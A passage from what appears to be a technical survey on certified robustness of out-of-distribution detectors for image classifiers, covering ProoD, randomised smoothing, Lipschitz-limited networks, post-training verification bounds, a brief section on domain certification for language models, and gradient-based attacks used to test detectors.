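The two terms of the detector's loss have equal weight, which amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are outliers and that each outlier has been manipulated as badly as the radius allows. Meinke and colleagues call this assumption highly conservative. It lowers $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ in general, which helps the guarantees but harms ordinary outlier detection.

They correct for it by adding a number $\Delta \ge 0$ to the score after training the detector and before training the classifier. If the detector were perfect, its score would give the true odds that an input is in-distribution:

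$$e^{g(x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{in})\, p(\text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})\, p(\text{out})}$$

Now let the assumed frequencies change to $\tilde{p}(\text{in})$ and $\tilde{p}(\text{out})$, while each kind of image looks the same as before. The odds at every input are multiplied by the same factor $e^\Delta$, where

$$\Delta = \log \frac{p(\text{out})\, \tilde{p}(\text{in})}{p(\text{in})\, \tilde{p}(\text{out})}.$$

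A shift of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, which means assuming that about 5% of inputs are outliers instead of 50%.

The shift weakens the certificates considerably. In the example above, the detector's output was at most 0.2, which corresponds to odds of at most 0.25. With $\Delta = 3$, the bound on the odds rises to about 5 and the bound on the detector's output to about 0.83. The bound on confidence then rises from 0.28 to about 0.85.

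The guaranteed AUC falls less than this suggests, because the shift also raises confidence on in-distribution images. For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph with a detector output of 0.6 and a classifier confidence of 80% has a combined confidence of 0.52 without the shift, well above the outlier's bound of 0.28. With $\Delta = 3$, its combined confidence rises to 0.78 but the outlier's bound rises to 0.85, so this pair now counts as wrongly ordered. A photograph with the same detector output and a classifier confidence of 95% would reach 0.92 and stay above the bound. As $\Delta$ grows, the bounds for nearly all outliers approach 1, and only photographs with a classifier confidence close to 1 remain above them.

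A large shift improves detection of unmodified outliers for the same reason. When $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is close to 1 for almost every input, the combined confidence is nearly the classifier's own, and the classifier is much better than the detector at recognising these outliers.

$\Delta$ cannot be learned together with the classifier's weights. Meinke and colleagues explain that it would become large, leaving an ordinary Outlier Exposure classifier without guarantees. A larger $\Delta$ raises confidence on the labelled images, which lowers the classifier's loss. The training outliers do little to counteract this because the classifier can keep its own confidence low on them, and no term of the loss penalises a high bound on the surrounding balls.

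In an application, an operator could set $\Delta$ from the expected share of outliers, but Meinke and colleagues did not have this information. They trained a separate classifier for each whole-number $\Delta$ from 0 to 6, all with the same detector, and compared them on images from the training outlier collection. Among the classifiers with a better ordinary AUC than Outlier Exposure, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If there were none, they chose the one with the best ordinary AUC. This gave a shift of 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet. In practice, $\Delta$ therefore trades guarantees against ordinary detection, and its interpretation in terms of outlier frequency is only approximate because the real detectors are far from perfect.

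### Guaranteed AUCs on three image collections

The table compares ProoD with its detector used alone. All guarantees are for $l_\infty$ balls of radius 0.01. Smooth noise is the blurred noise already used to test GOOD.

| In-distribution | Outliers | Detector alone: AUC | Detector alone: guaranteed AUC | ProoD: AUC | ProoD: guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 57.1% | 89.8% | 46.1% |
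| | House numbers (SVHN) | 72.6% | 65.6% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| | Classrooms (LSUN) | 78.1% | 71.5% | 100.0% | 58.3% |
| | Smooth noise | 59.2% | 49.7% | 99.9% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 52.1% | 76.6% | 17.3% |
| | House numbers (SVHN) | 61.0% | 58.2% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| | Classrooms (LSUN) | 70.4% | 66.9% | 100.0% | 22.5% |
| | Smooth noise | 29.6% | 26.4% | 98.9% | 9.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 81.5% | 76.8% | 96.9% | 57.5% |
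| | Aircraft | 92.8% | 89.3% | 99.8% | 67.4% |
| | Cars | 90.7% | 86.9% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| | Smooth noise | 81.0% | 74.0% | 98.6% | 52.7% |

The detector alone is poor at ordinary detection. For CIFAR-100, it gives smooth noise higher scores than real photographs most of the time. The classifier compensates because Outlier Exposure has trained it to give low confidence on unmodified outliers. When both class distributions in the mixture formula are close to uniform, the result is too, regardless of $p(\text{in} \mid x)$. If someone alters the outlier so that the classifier becomes confident, the detector's output still limits the combined confidence. Meinke and colleagues call this redundancy the key idea of ProoD.

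Their claim that the detector keeps the result close to uniform in the second case is somewhat optimistic. It fits a bound of 0.28 but not the 0.85 that remains after the shift. The guarantee is also weaker in the table, where ProoD's guaranteed AUC is lower than the detector's own in every row.

The loss is largest for CIFAR-100. A shift of 5 multiplies the odds by 148, which raises a detector bound of 0.2 to 0.97. A photograph then needs more than 97% confidence to rank above an outlier with that bound, and classifiers reach confidence that high less often with a hundred classes, many of them similar. When Meinke and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images for the training outliers, their procedure gave a shift of only 1 for CIFAR-100, and the guaranteed AUCs rose to between 23.1% and 33.9% on the same four kinds of outlier. The different training images may also have contributed.

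In all twelve rows, attacks brought ProoD's AUC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guarantee, so the low values are not due to a loose proof. A tighter method than IBP would barely change them, because an attacker can give most outliers higher confidence than most CIFAR-100 photographs. The same attacks reduced plain Outlier Exposure's AUC to at most 0.7% for CIFAR-100 and 2.7% for CIFAR-10, so even ProoD's weaker guarantees improve on a classifier without a detector.

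Uniform noise is an exception. For CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed AUC on uniform noise is 35.0%, while its AUC under attack is 94.7%. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack might lower the AUC under attack. The gap may also arise because the certificate treats the classifier as completely fooled, while the classifier may be hard to fool near noise. The detector alone had an AUC of 46.7% both under attack and in the guarantee, so the bound on its output is evidently tight, and the uncertainty is about the classifier, for which ProoD has no proof.

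As far as Meinke and colleagues knew, their results for Restricted ImageNet were the first such guarantees for high-resolution images. They expected flowers to be difficult because the nine animal types include insects, which often sit on flowers in photographs. Aircraft and cars may have been easier partly because ImageNet has classes for airliners and several kinds of car, so the training outliers already contained such objects. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that guarantees carry over to new kinds of outlier, at least for house numbers and noise, which look little like photographs from OpenImages.

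The certificates also extend beyond the radius used in training. At a radius of 8/255, about three times the training radius, ProoD's guaranteed AUC for CIFAR-10 fell from 46.1% to 39.2% on CIFAR-100 photographs and from 58.3% to 50.2% on the classrooms.

For CIFAR-10, ProoD's guarantee is about equal to that of GOOD₈₀ trained on the same outliers when the test images are CIFAR-100 photographs, and ten points higher on house numbers. It is twelve points lower on classrooms, and on smooth noise it is 38.2% against GOOD₈₀'s 72.9%. The sizes of the guarantees only partly support the claim in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* that combining ideas from CCU and GOOD keeps all their strengths and none of their weaknesses.

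### Larger detectors

Meinke and colleagues found no relation between a detector's size and its guaranteed AUC. They trained ten detectors for CIFAR-10 with five to eight layers and different widths, covering roughly a hundredfold range in the number of parameters. The guaranteed AUC of the detectors alone stayed between about 58% and 63% on CIFAR-100 photographs and between about 69% and 74% on Tiny Images.

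The detector's guaranteed AUC is close to its ordinary AUC, which suggests that the difficulty lies in recognising outliers even without an attacker. On CIFAR-100, the standard detector's guaranteed AUC is 57.1%, and its ordinary AUC is only 62.9%. Training for tight bounds produces a network whose output changes little within each ball, but such a network recognises few outliers. The experiment indicates that adding parameters does not solve this problem. All ten networks were convolutional and trained with IBP, so a different architecture or training method might still solve it.

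### Adding the detector to a finished classifier

The classifier can be trained without the detector. In a version called ProoD-S, Meinke and colleagues took a classifier already trained with Outlier Exposure and inserted its probabilities into the mixture formula. The classifier's predicted labels stay the same, so a company could add certificates to an existing system without retraining its classifier.

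| In-distribution and outliers | Outlier Exposure: AUC | ProoD-S: AUC | ProoD-S: guaranteed AUC | ProoD: guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 91.1% | 89.3% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 97.3% | 97.3% | 51.8% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 77.4% | 17.2% | 17.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | 96.9% | 96.9% | 50.1% | 57.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet, aircraft | 99.7% | 99.7% | 59.7% | 67.4% |

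Most of the guarantee comes from attaching the detector. Semi-joint training adds one or two points for CIFAR-10, almost nothing for CIFAR-100 and seven or more for Restricted ImageNet. With the same detector and shift, both versions have identical bounds on the outliers, so the gain can only come from higher confidence on in-distribution images. The gain for CIFAR-10 is not much larger than chance variation, since the guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 photographs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across five complete training runs with Tiny Images.

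Meinke and colleagues also attached the detector to a CIFAR-10 classifier that other researchers had trained to keep its labels stable under attack. With or without the detector, this classifier correctly labels 87.35% of unmodified test images, and 58.5% when each pixel may change by up to 8/255. They had no reason to expect much improvement in outlier detection, since the classifier was already hard to attack around outliers. Adding the detector still slightly raised the AUC under attack, at radius 0.01, on all four outlier sets, for example from 75.3% to 75.6% on CIFAR-100 photographs. The ordinary AUC rose on three sets and fell by 0.1 points on the fourth.

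The guaranteed AUC was only 14.3% on CIFAR-100 photographs and at most 18.8% on the other sets. The detector's certificate does not account for the classifier's robustness, so the guarantees inevitably fell far below the results under attack. They are also much lower than ProoD-S's 44.7%, probably because classifiers trained in this way tend to be less confident about real photographs. Even if the confidence bound is valid for every outlier, the guaranteed AUC is low when the classifier's confidence on in-distribution images does not exceed that bound.

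Franco and colleagues also tested ProoD with a denoiser in front of the classifier. ProoD alone does not stabilise labels, and an attack that changed each pixel by up to 2/255 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 2.7%. The denoiser adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of network trained to reconstruct noisy pictures. The detector still receives the original image. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 73.3% with the denoiser, though they note that the randomness makes standard attacks much less effective, so the true figure may be lower.

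The average guaranteed AUC over their outlier datasets barely changed, from 59.6% to 59.5%. When they retrained the networks themselves, ProoD averaged 63.4% for CIFAR-10, which independently confirms that its training works. Adding the denoiser lowered this to 59.9% and lowered the CIFAR-100 average from 37.7% to 29.7%. Changing the classifier cannot affect the bounds on outliers, but it can lower the guaranteed AUC by making the classifier less confident on in-distribution images.

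## Certificates from random noise and from verifying trained networks

GOOD and ProoD give useful certificates only because their training keeps the interval bounds tight. Other methods can certify networks that were not trained for certification. Randomised smoothing replaces the confidence at an image with an average over many noisy copies of it, and this average cannot change abruptly as the image changes. Another approach leaves the trained network unchanged and computes a tighter bound, which takes a minute or more per image.

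### Averaging confidence over noise

Let $F_k(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to class $k$. The smoothed classifier averages this probability over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value:

$$G_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\bigl[F_k(x + \delta)\bigr]$$

Two images that are close together have almost the same noisy copies, so their averages are similar however erratic $F_k$ is. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks whose output can change only at a limited rate, gives a bound for the $l_2$ ball, which contains all inputs within Euclidean distance $r$ of $x$:

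$$\max_{\|u - x\|_2 \le r} G_k(u) \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\bigl(G_k(x)\bigr) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The formula comes from the worst possible $F_k$. Among all $F_k$ whose average at $x$ is $p$, the one with the highest average at a point $u$ at distance $r$ equals 1 where noise around $u$ is most common relative to noise around $x$, and 0 elsewhere. The ratio of the two noise densities depends only on the position along the line from $x$ to $u$, so the region where $F_k = 1$ is everything beyond a flat boundary. This boundary must be at distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$ for the average at $x$ to be $p$. It is closer to $u$ than to $x$ by $r$, which gives the formula. Because this $F_k$ attains the bound, no better bound is possible from $p$ alone.

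For example, suppose the smoothed confidence at an outlier is 20%, with $\sigma = 0.12$ and $r = 0.1$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.2)$ is −0.842 and $r/\sigma$ is 0.833. Their sum is about −0.008, so the smoothed confidence is at most 49.7% anywhere in the ball. For $r = 0.2$, the bound rises to 79.5%. Doubling $\sigma$ would bring it back to 49.7% if the confidence at the outlier stayed at 20%.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies smoothing to this average and to the margin, the leading class's advantage over the runner-up. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced median smoothing, which replaces the average with a median, for object detectors, whose outputs, unlike probabilities, have no fixed range. A few extreme values can shift the average of such outputs a long way but hardly affect the median.

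The bound for the median follows from applying the formula to whether a noisy copy scores above some value $t$. With $r/\sigma = 0.833$, if no more than 20.2% of the noisy copies of $x$ score above $t$, then no more than half of the noisy copies of any other image in the ball do. The median anywhere in the ball is therefore at most the 79.8th percentile of the scores at the centre. In general, it is at most the $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantile of those scores.

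### A probable bound on a different model

Nobody can calculate the average over all possible noise exactly, so a program estimates it from samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes the procedure for labels. The program counts how often noisy copies receive the leading label and uses a binomial confidence interval to account for sampling error. For an average confidence, Hoeffding's inequality provides the margin of error. With 10,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the margin is 1.9 percentage points, so a measured average of 18.1% gives an upper limit of 20% to use in the formula. If someone certified 10,000 images in this way, up to ten certificates could be false on average.

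The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may have 99% confidence at an image whose noisy copies average 20%, and at many other points in the ball. An operator who wants the guarantee must therefore use the average over noisy copies for every decision.

The noise can also hide the features that the detector needs. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) uses smoothing to certify a detector's decisions to accept or reject photographs of manufactured items, and repeats this at several thresholds to obtain a certified AUC. The paper lists the noise level as a major limitation because strong noise can cover a defect and make the item look normal.

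### Certified decisions of Dirichlet models

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) applied smoothing to networks that predict a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over the class probabilities. Its parameters work like counts of evidence. With two classes, softmax confidence is 50% whether the counts are 1 and 1 or 100 and 100, but the lower counts mean the network has little evidence about the input.

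The detector measures uncertainty by the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which describes how spread out the distribution is, and rejects the image if the entropy exceeds a threshold. Smoothing then takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. If a proportion $p > 1/2$ of them gives the same decision, the vote stays the same within an $l_2$ radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This certifies the decision to accept or reject but gives no upper bound on confidence.

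The table shows the share of images with a certificate for the correct decision, followed by the mean radius. PriorNet and PostNet are two of the four Dirichlet models tested. The in-distribution images are from CIFAR-10, and the outliers are images of house numbers.

| Model | Noise $\sigma$ | CIFAR-10 images certified as in-distribution | House numbers certified as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 0.1 | 83.2%, 0.26 | 3.7%, 0.10 |
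| PriorNet | 0.5 | 100%, 1.47 | 0% |
| PostNet | 0.1 | 23.6%, 0.17 | 99.3%, 0.23 |
| PostNet | 0.5 | 0% | 100%, 1.37 |
| PostNet, trained with noise | 0.1 | 63.3%, 0.26 | 93.4%, 0.26 |
| PostNet, trained with noise | 0.5 | 65.3%, 0.86 | 73.2%, 0.63 |

With strong noise, PostNet's certificates for house-number images have a large radius, but the detector rejects everything, including the in-distribution CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of those photographs also receives a certificate for this wrong decision, with a mean radius of 1.30. PriorNet instead accepts everything. Certificates for outliers are therefore uninformative unless one also knows how the detector treats in-distribution images.

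Training with noise gave PostNet a much better balance, but training against attacks did not help in the same way. PriorNet, trained against attacks on its labels, certified 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images and no house numbers at $\sigma = 0.1$, but no CIFAR-10 images and all house numbers at $\sigma = 0.2$. Kopetzki and colleagues found no setting in which both kinds of certificate worked equally well.

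### A denoiser before the classifier

Most classifiers lose much of their accuracy on noisy images, so Franco and colleagues remove the noise before classification. Their system, DISTRO, combines ProoD with a diffusion model, as described above.

A diffusion model is trained for a particular noise level at each time step $t$. *Beyond Classification* (2025) matches the image's noise to this level by choosing the step at which $(1 - \alpha_t)/\alpha_t = \sigma^2$, where $\alpha_t$ is a constant for each step, and multiplying the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. DISTRO denoises only once. With repeated denoising, the image's content would come increasingly from the diffusion model, which is a particular danger for outliers because they could be turned into something familiar. Franco and colleagues report that a single step does not do this, and the ordinary AUC stayed at 98.7%.

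They retested pretrained CIFAR-10 models with 10,000 noisy copies per image. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of test photographs for which smoothing certifies the correct label at some radius above zero. The AUC under attack is the average over their outlier datasets when the attack changes each pixel by at most 0.01.

| Model | Certified accuracy, $\sigma = 0.12$ | Certified accuracy, $\sigma = 0.25$ | AUC under attack |
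|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 31.5% | 10.9% | 37.9% |
| GOOD | 17.3% | 10.3% | 78.1% |
| ProoD | 33.9% | 13.5% | 64.2% |
| DISTRO | 82.8% | 65.6% | 83.2% |

The denoiser clearly helps with labels. The AUC under attack is weaker evidence, again because of the denoiser's randomness.

Franco and colleagues also derive an $l_2$ bound on confidence. If the smoothed confidence $p$ at $x$ is above 50%, then within a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ it is at most

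$$p + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This is of little use for outliers, because a good detector gives them low confidence and the theorem does not apply below 50%. At $p = 60\%$ and $\sigma = 0.12$, the radius is 0.030 and the bound is 80.2%, whereas the formula from *Lipschitz Thinking* gives 69.4% for the same ball. When $p$ is above about 66%, the bound exceeds 100% and excludes nothing. The formula from *Lipschitz Thinking* works for any $p$ and any radius.

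Their "guaranteed" $l_2$ AUC, which was 89.0% for DISTRO, 52.4% for ProoD and 36.5% for GOOD, is therefore not a guaranteed AUC in the usual sense. They gave a score of 0 to every image with a smoothed confidence of 50% or less, although its confidence may be higher elsewhere in a ball. They also used upper bounds for in-distribution images, and the radius differs from image to image. The AUC is a poor measure of robustness, since ATOM, a detector trained on attacked outliers, scored 97.2% even though its certified accuracy at the same noise level was 0.

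Franco and colleagues suggest requiring a radius of at least $\epsilon\sqrt{D}$, so that the $l_2$ ball contains the per-pixel cube. For CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 0.01$, this radius is 0.554. With $\sigma = 0.12$ and 10,000 samples, the binomial test can certify a radius of at most about 0.38, even if every noisy copy gives the same result. No image could therefore meet the requirement.

### Smoothing without a certificate

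Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use the same kind of noise but prove no bound. Their method, ROSS, calculates a detection score for each of 25 noisy copies of an image, then uses the median score and the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the scores from the median. When the median is above a threshold that 95% of in-distribution images exceed, ROSS adds a bonus that grows as the deviation shrinks. The idea is that scores fluctuate less around in-distribution images.

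The median alone could be certified, but 25 noisy copies are far too few to do so for the attacks in the paper. If the noise and the attack are both measured on pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 2/255 per pixel can have an $l_2$ length of 0.43, more than four times the noise level of 0.1. The bound on the median would then be a score that only about seven in a million noisy copies exceed. The bonus grows without limit as the deviation approaches zero, so a certificate that includes the bonus would also have to prove that the deviation cannot become very small anywhere in the ball.

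ROSS improves measured robustness. Under an attack that raised outliers' scores with changes of up to 8/255, the AUC for CIFAR-10 was 3.8% with ordinary softmax confidence and 52.7% with ROSS, which is still close to guessing. The attack followed the gradient of the original score. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack aimed directly at ROSS, but it was weaker.

Their results also show that stronger noise makes detection worse. For another score, GEN, the AUC without an attack fell from 91.2% at $\sigma = 0.025$ to 84.7% at 0.1 and 58.8% at 0.25. A larger $\sigma$ lets smoothing certify a larger ball only if the averages still separate the two kinds of image, and at 0.25 they barely did.

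### Networks with limited sensitivity

A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Smoothing enforces such a limit by averaging, after the network is built. A designer can instead build the limit into the layers. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that certification then needs only one run of the network and no random samples.

A bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the logit vector gives a confidence certificate for outliers. If $L = 1$, the difference between two logits changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$ within an $l_2$ ball of radius $r$. If all ten logits are equal at an outlier, no difference exceeds 0.71 in a ball of radius 0.5, and confidence there is at most 18.4%. But a classifier may need larger logits to be confident about ordinary photographs. Multiplying all logits by ten also multiplies $L$ by ten, which raises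 the bound on confidence to 99.2%.

Recent work has used limited sensitivity for related tasks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses it to detect altered in-distribution images. To change the label, an attack must first eliminate the original label's margin and then create one for the new label. If the original margin was large and the attack is small, the new margin must be small, which makes the attack detectable. This argument concerns images that had a correct label to begin with. *LipSSD* (2026) builds the limit into an object detector. Training takes about twice as long and running the detector requires no extra computation, but the paper leaves certification for future work.

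Some certificates for outlier detectors limit other quantities, such as false alarms, meaning rejected in-distribution inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives such a certificate for a detector that keeps learning from incoming data, which may include outliers. As the outliers imitated in-distribution data more closely, the false-alarm rate did not rise, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

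### Verifying a network after training

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) calculates confidence bounds for networks trained without regard to certification. The networks' outputs are random, either because the weights follow a probability distribution (Bayesian networks) or because each run switches off a random selection of units (dropout networks). The prediction is the softmax output averaged over this randomness, and the paper bounds its maximum over an $l_\infty$ ball.

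Interval bounds are loose because they treat connected quantities as independent. The verification method restores some of the connection through penalty functions. Let $x_0$ be the input, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the successive layer outputs and $c(x_n)$ the softmax probability of one class. For any functions $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, the average probability of that class is at most

$$\max_{x_0} \mathbb{E}[\lambda_1(x_1) \mid x_0] + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \max_{x_k} \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] - \lambda_k(x_k)\bigr) + \max_{x_n} \bigl(c(x_n) - \lambda_n(x_n)\bigr).$$

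For the values that occur in the network, each $\lambda_k$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the $\lambda$ terms cancel on average and only $c$ remains. Maximising each term separately can only increase the total. The bound is therefore valid for every choice of $\lambda$, and gradient descent searches for a $\lambda$ that makes it small.

The two-input network from the explanation of IBP shows the benefit. Its hidden units are $\text{ReLU}(a)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-a)$, where $a = x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the logit difference is their sum. With all penalties at zero, each unit contributes its maximum of 0.2, which gives IBP's bound of 0.4. If each unit's penalty is instead half its input, the two penalties cancel at the input layer, because the units receive $a$ and $-a$. Each unit then contributes the maximum of $\text{ReLU}(z) - z/2$, which is 0.1,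 so the bound is 0.2, the exact maximum of the logit difference.

Berrada and colleagues use linear penalties, for which every step except the last has a simple solution. The last step contains the softmax function, and they solve it exactly by considering whether each logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. Ten classes give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations, which computers can check in parallel. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, which would give about $5 \times 10^{47}$ combinations, too many to check.

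They tested a Bayesian network and a dropout network on MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as outliers, and three dropout networks on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers. The table compares the AUC their method guarantees with the AUC guaranteed by simpler layer-by-layer bounds. The times combine the median time for the simpler bounds with the additional time for the optimisation.

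| Network | Radius | Guaranteed AUC, simpler bounds | Guaranteed AUC, optimised | AUC under attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Bayesian | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% | 79 |
| | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% | 75 |
| MNIST, dropout | 0.01 | 0% | 29.8% | 71.6% | 106 |
| | 0.05 | 0% | 3.1% | 44.0% | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, smallest dropout | 0.001 | 0% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, largest dropout | 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% | 67.4% | 420 |

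The optimisation improves every guarantee, but wide gaps to the attack results remain. Weak attacks may explain some of the gap. For the Bayesian network, the AUC under attack is higher at the larger radius. Enlarging the ball cannot raise the true worst-case AUC, so the attack at that radius must have missed the worst inputs.

No direct comparison with networks trained for IBP is available. On CIFAR-100 photographs, GOOD₈₀ has a guaranteed AUC of 42.3% and ProoD has 46.1%, both at a radius of 0.01, ten times the radius in the table. Training for tight bounds thus gave stronger guarantees over larger balls, as far as such different networks can be compared. IBP could certify nothing for an ordinary Outlier Exposure network until the radius fell to one ten-millionth. A guaranteed AUC of 29.5% at 0.001 is still a considerable advance for a network not trained to be certified, although this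 network is small, with about half a million parameters.

The method can also replace the worst case with random noise. Berrada and colleagues bounded a deterministic MNIST network's average confidence when each pixel receives independent, zero-mean noise of at most 0.04, without assuming a particular noise distribution. Accounting for the randomness raised the guaranteed AUC from 5.4% to 23.2%, but took over 16 minutes per image. The certificate covers sensor noise, but not an attacker who coordinates changes across pixels.

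### Shape, certainty and cost

| Certificate | Region | Certainty | Cost per input | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | Ellipsoid, or everything far away | Certain | Distances to 200 centres | A density model combined with the classifier |
| Interval bounds | $l_\infty$ cube | Certain | About two runs of the certified network | Training for tight bounds; ProoD needs this only for its detector |
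| Randomised smoothing | $l_2$ ball | Stated probability | Typically 10,000 runs | Any classifier, but the operator must use its smoothed version |
| Limited sensitivity | Usually $l_2$ ball | Certain | One run | Specially designed layers |
| Optimised bounds of Berrada and colleagues | $l_\infty$ cube | Certain | 75 to 420 seconds | Small networks with few classes |

The optimised bounds hold with certainty even though the networks are random, because the bounds apply to the exact average over all random runs. A deployed dropout network that averages only a few runs can exceed them by chance.

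The numbers are hard to compare because the regions have different shapes. A cube of radius 0.01 allows every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by two and a half brightness steps. An $l_2$ ball of radius 0.1 allows a single value to change by 25 steps, but less than half a step per value if the change is spread evenly over the image. To cover the whole cube, smoothing would have to certify a ball of radius 0.554. For an outlier with 20% smoothed confidence and $\sigma = 0.12$, the upper bound on confidence would then be above 99.9%. With $\sigma = 0.554$ and the same smoothed confidence, it would be 56%, but noise this strong hides most of the picture.

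### Bounding a language model's answers

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) limits the probability that a language model gives a particular answer outside its intended subject, such as tax advice from a medical chatbot. A small reference model, trained only on texts about the subject, assigns a probability $G(y)$ to each answer $y$ without seeing the user's prompt. The main model proposes an answer of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words), and the system accepts it only if the main model's probability for it is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, where the operator chooses $k$. After $T$ failed attempts the system declines to answer. Each attempt can therefore produce $y$ with probability at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, and the whole system with probability at most $T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y)$, whatever the prompt. For a ten-token answer with $G(y) = 2^{-100}$, $k = 5$ and one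 attempt, this bound is $2^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$. In a medical test, the method limited every answer in a set of off-topic examples to a probability of at most $10^{-5}$, but it also rejected 15% of legitimate answers. As in ProoD, a small model limits a larger one, but this certificate covers every possible input and only one answer at a time, whereas a classifier's certificate covers all its classes over a limited region of inputs. There are so many off-topic answers that their total probability can be high even if each one is very unlikely.

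## Attacks on outlier detectors with and without certificates

Most outlier detectors have no certificate, and the usual evidence that they are robust is a failed attack. An attack gives only a lower bound on the highest confidence in the ball around an outlier. Without a certificate, the true maximum could be anywhere from that bound to 100%. A successful attack does prove that a detector is fragile, because one altered outlier with high confidence is a counterexample to robustness.

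### Flat regions and starting points

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient uphill and returns the image to the ball whenever a step leaves it. PGD stalls in the flat regions that training on outliers tends to produce.

For example, suppose a two-class network has one input $x$ and its logits differ by $1{,}000 \cdot \max(0, x - 0.505)$. The ball around 0.5 with radius 0.01 extends from 0.49 to 0.51. At the centre, confidence is 50% and the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based search that starts there never moves, but confidence is 99.3% at 0.51. A random starting point has a 25% chance of landing where the gradient is nonzero. If the network reacted only when 20 pixels were all in the top quarter of their ranges, that chance would be about one in a trillion.

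Meinke and colleagues therefore combined several attacks. On the CIFAR datasets, they ran one version of PGD for 500 steps with five random restarts. They ran another for 200 steps from seven starting points: the image with its contrast reduced as far as the ball allows, three random points in the ball, and three copies of the image with very faint noise. They also used Square Attack, which needs no gradient, with 5,000 queries to the network. Every attack directly maximised the score that the detector uses, which is not always the softmax confidence.

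The strongest attack can differ between datasets. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a detector of faulty products against pixel changes of up to 8/255. On MVTec-AD, the detector's AUC was 76.2% under ordinary PGD and 67.1% under an attack adapted to the detector that averaged the gradient over ten random shifts. On VisA, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, with an AUC of 61.8% compared with 62.5% under the adapted attack.

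### The retest of ATOM and ACET

Like ACET, ATOM trains against attacks on outliers, but it first selects informative outliers (outlier mining). It also adds an extra class for outliers and uses that class's probability as the detection score. ATOM's developers published trained ACET and ATOM models built to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and reported nearly perfect adversarial AUCs for them.

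Meinke and colleagues attacked these models at the easier radius of 0.01, less than a third of 8/255. The table shows the adversarial AUCs.

| Outliers | ATOM, CIFAR-10 | ACET, CIFAR-10 | ATOM, CIFAR-100 | ACET, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR collection | 14.4% | 80.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8.6% | 87.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 40.0% | 95.0% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
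| Smooth noise | 18.8% | 98.3% | 15.0% | 0.3% |

Without an attack, 14 of the 16 AUCs were above 90%. The low AUCs under attack are conclusive, since a successful attack shows that the detector can be fooled. ACET's high AUCs under attack for CIFAR-10 remain provisional because a stronger attack might lower them.

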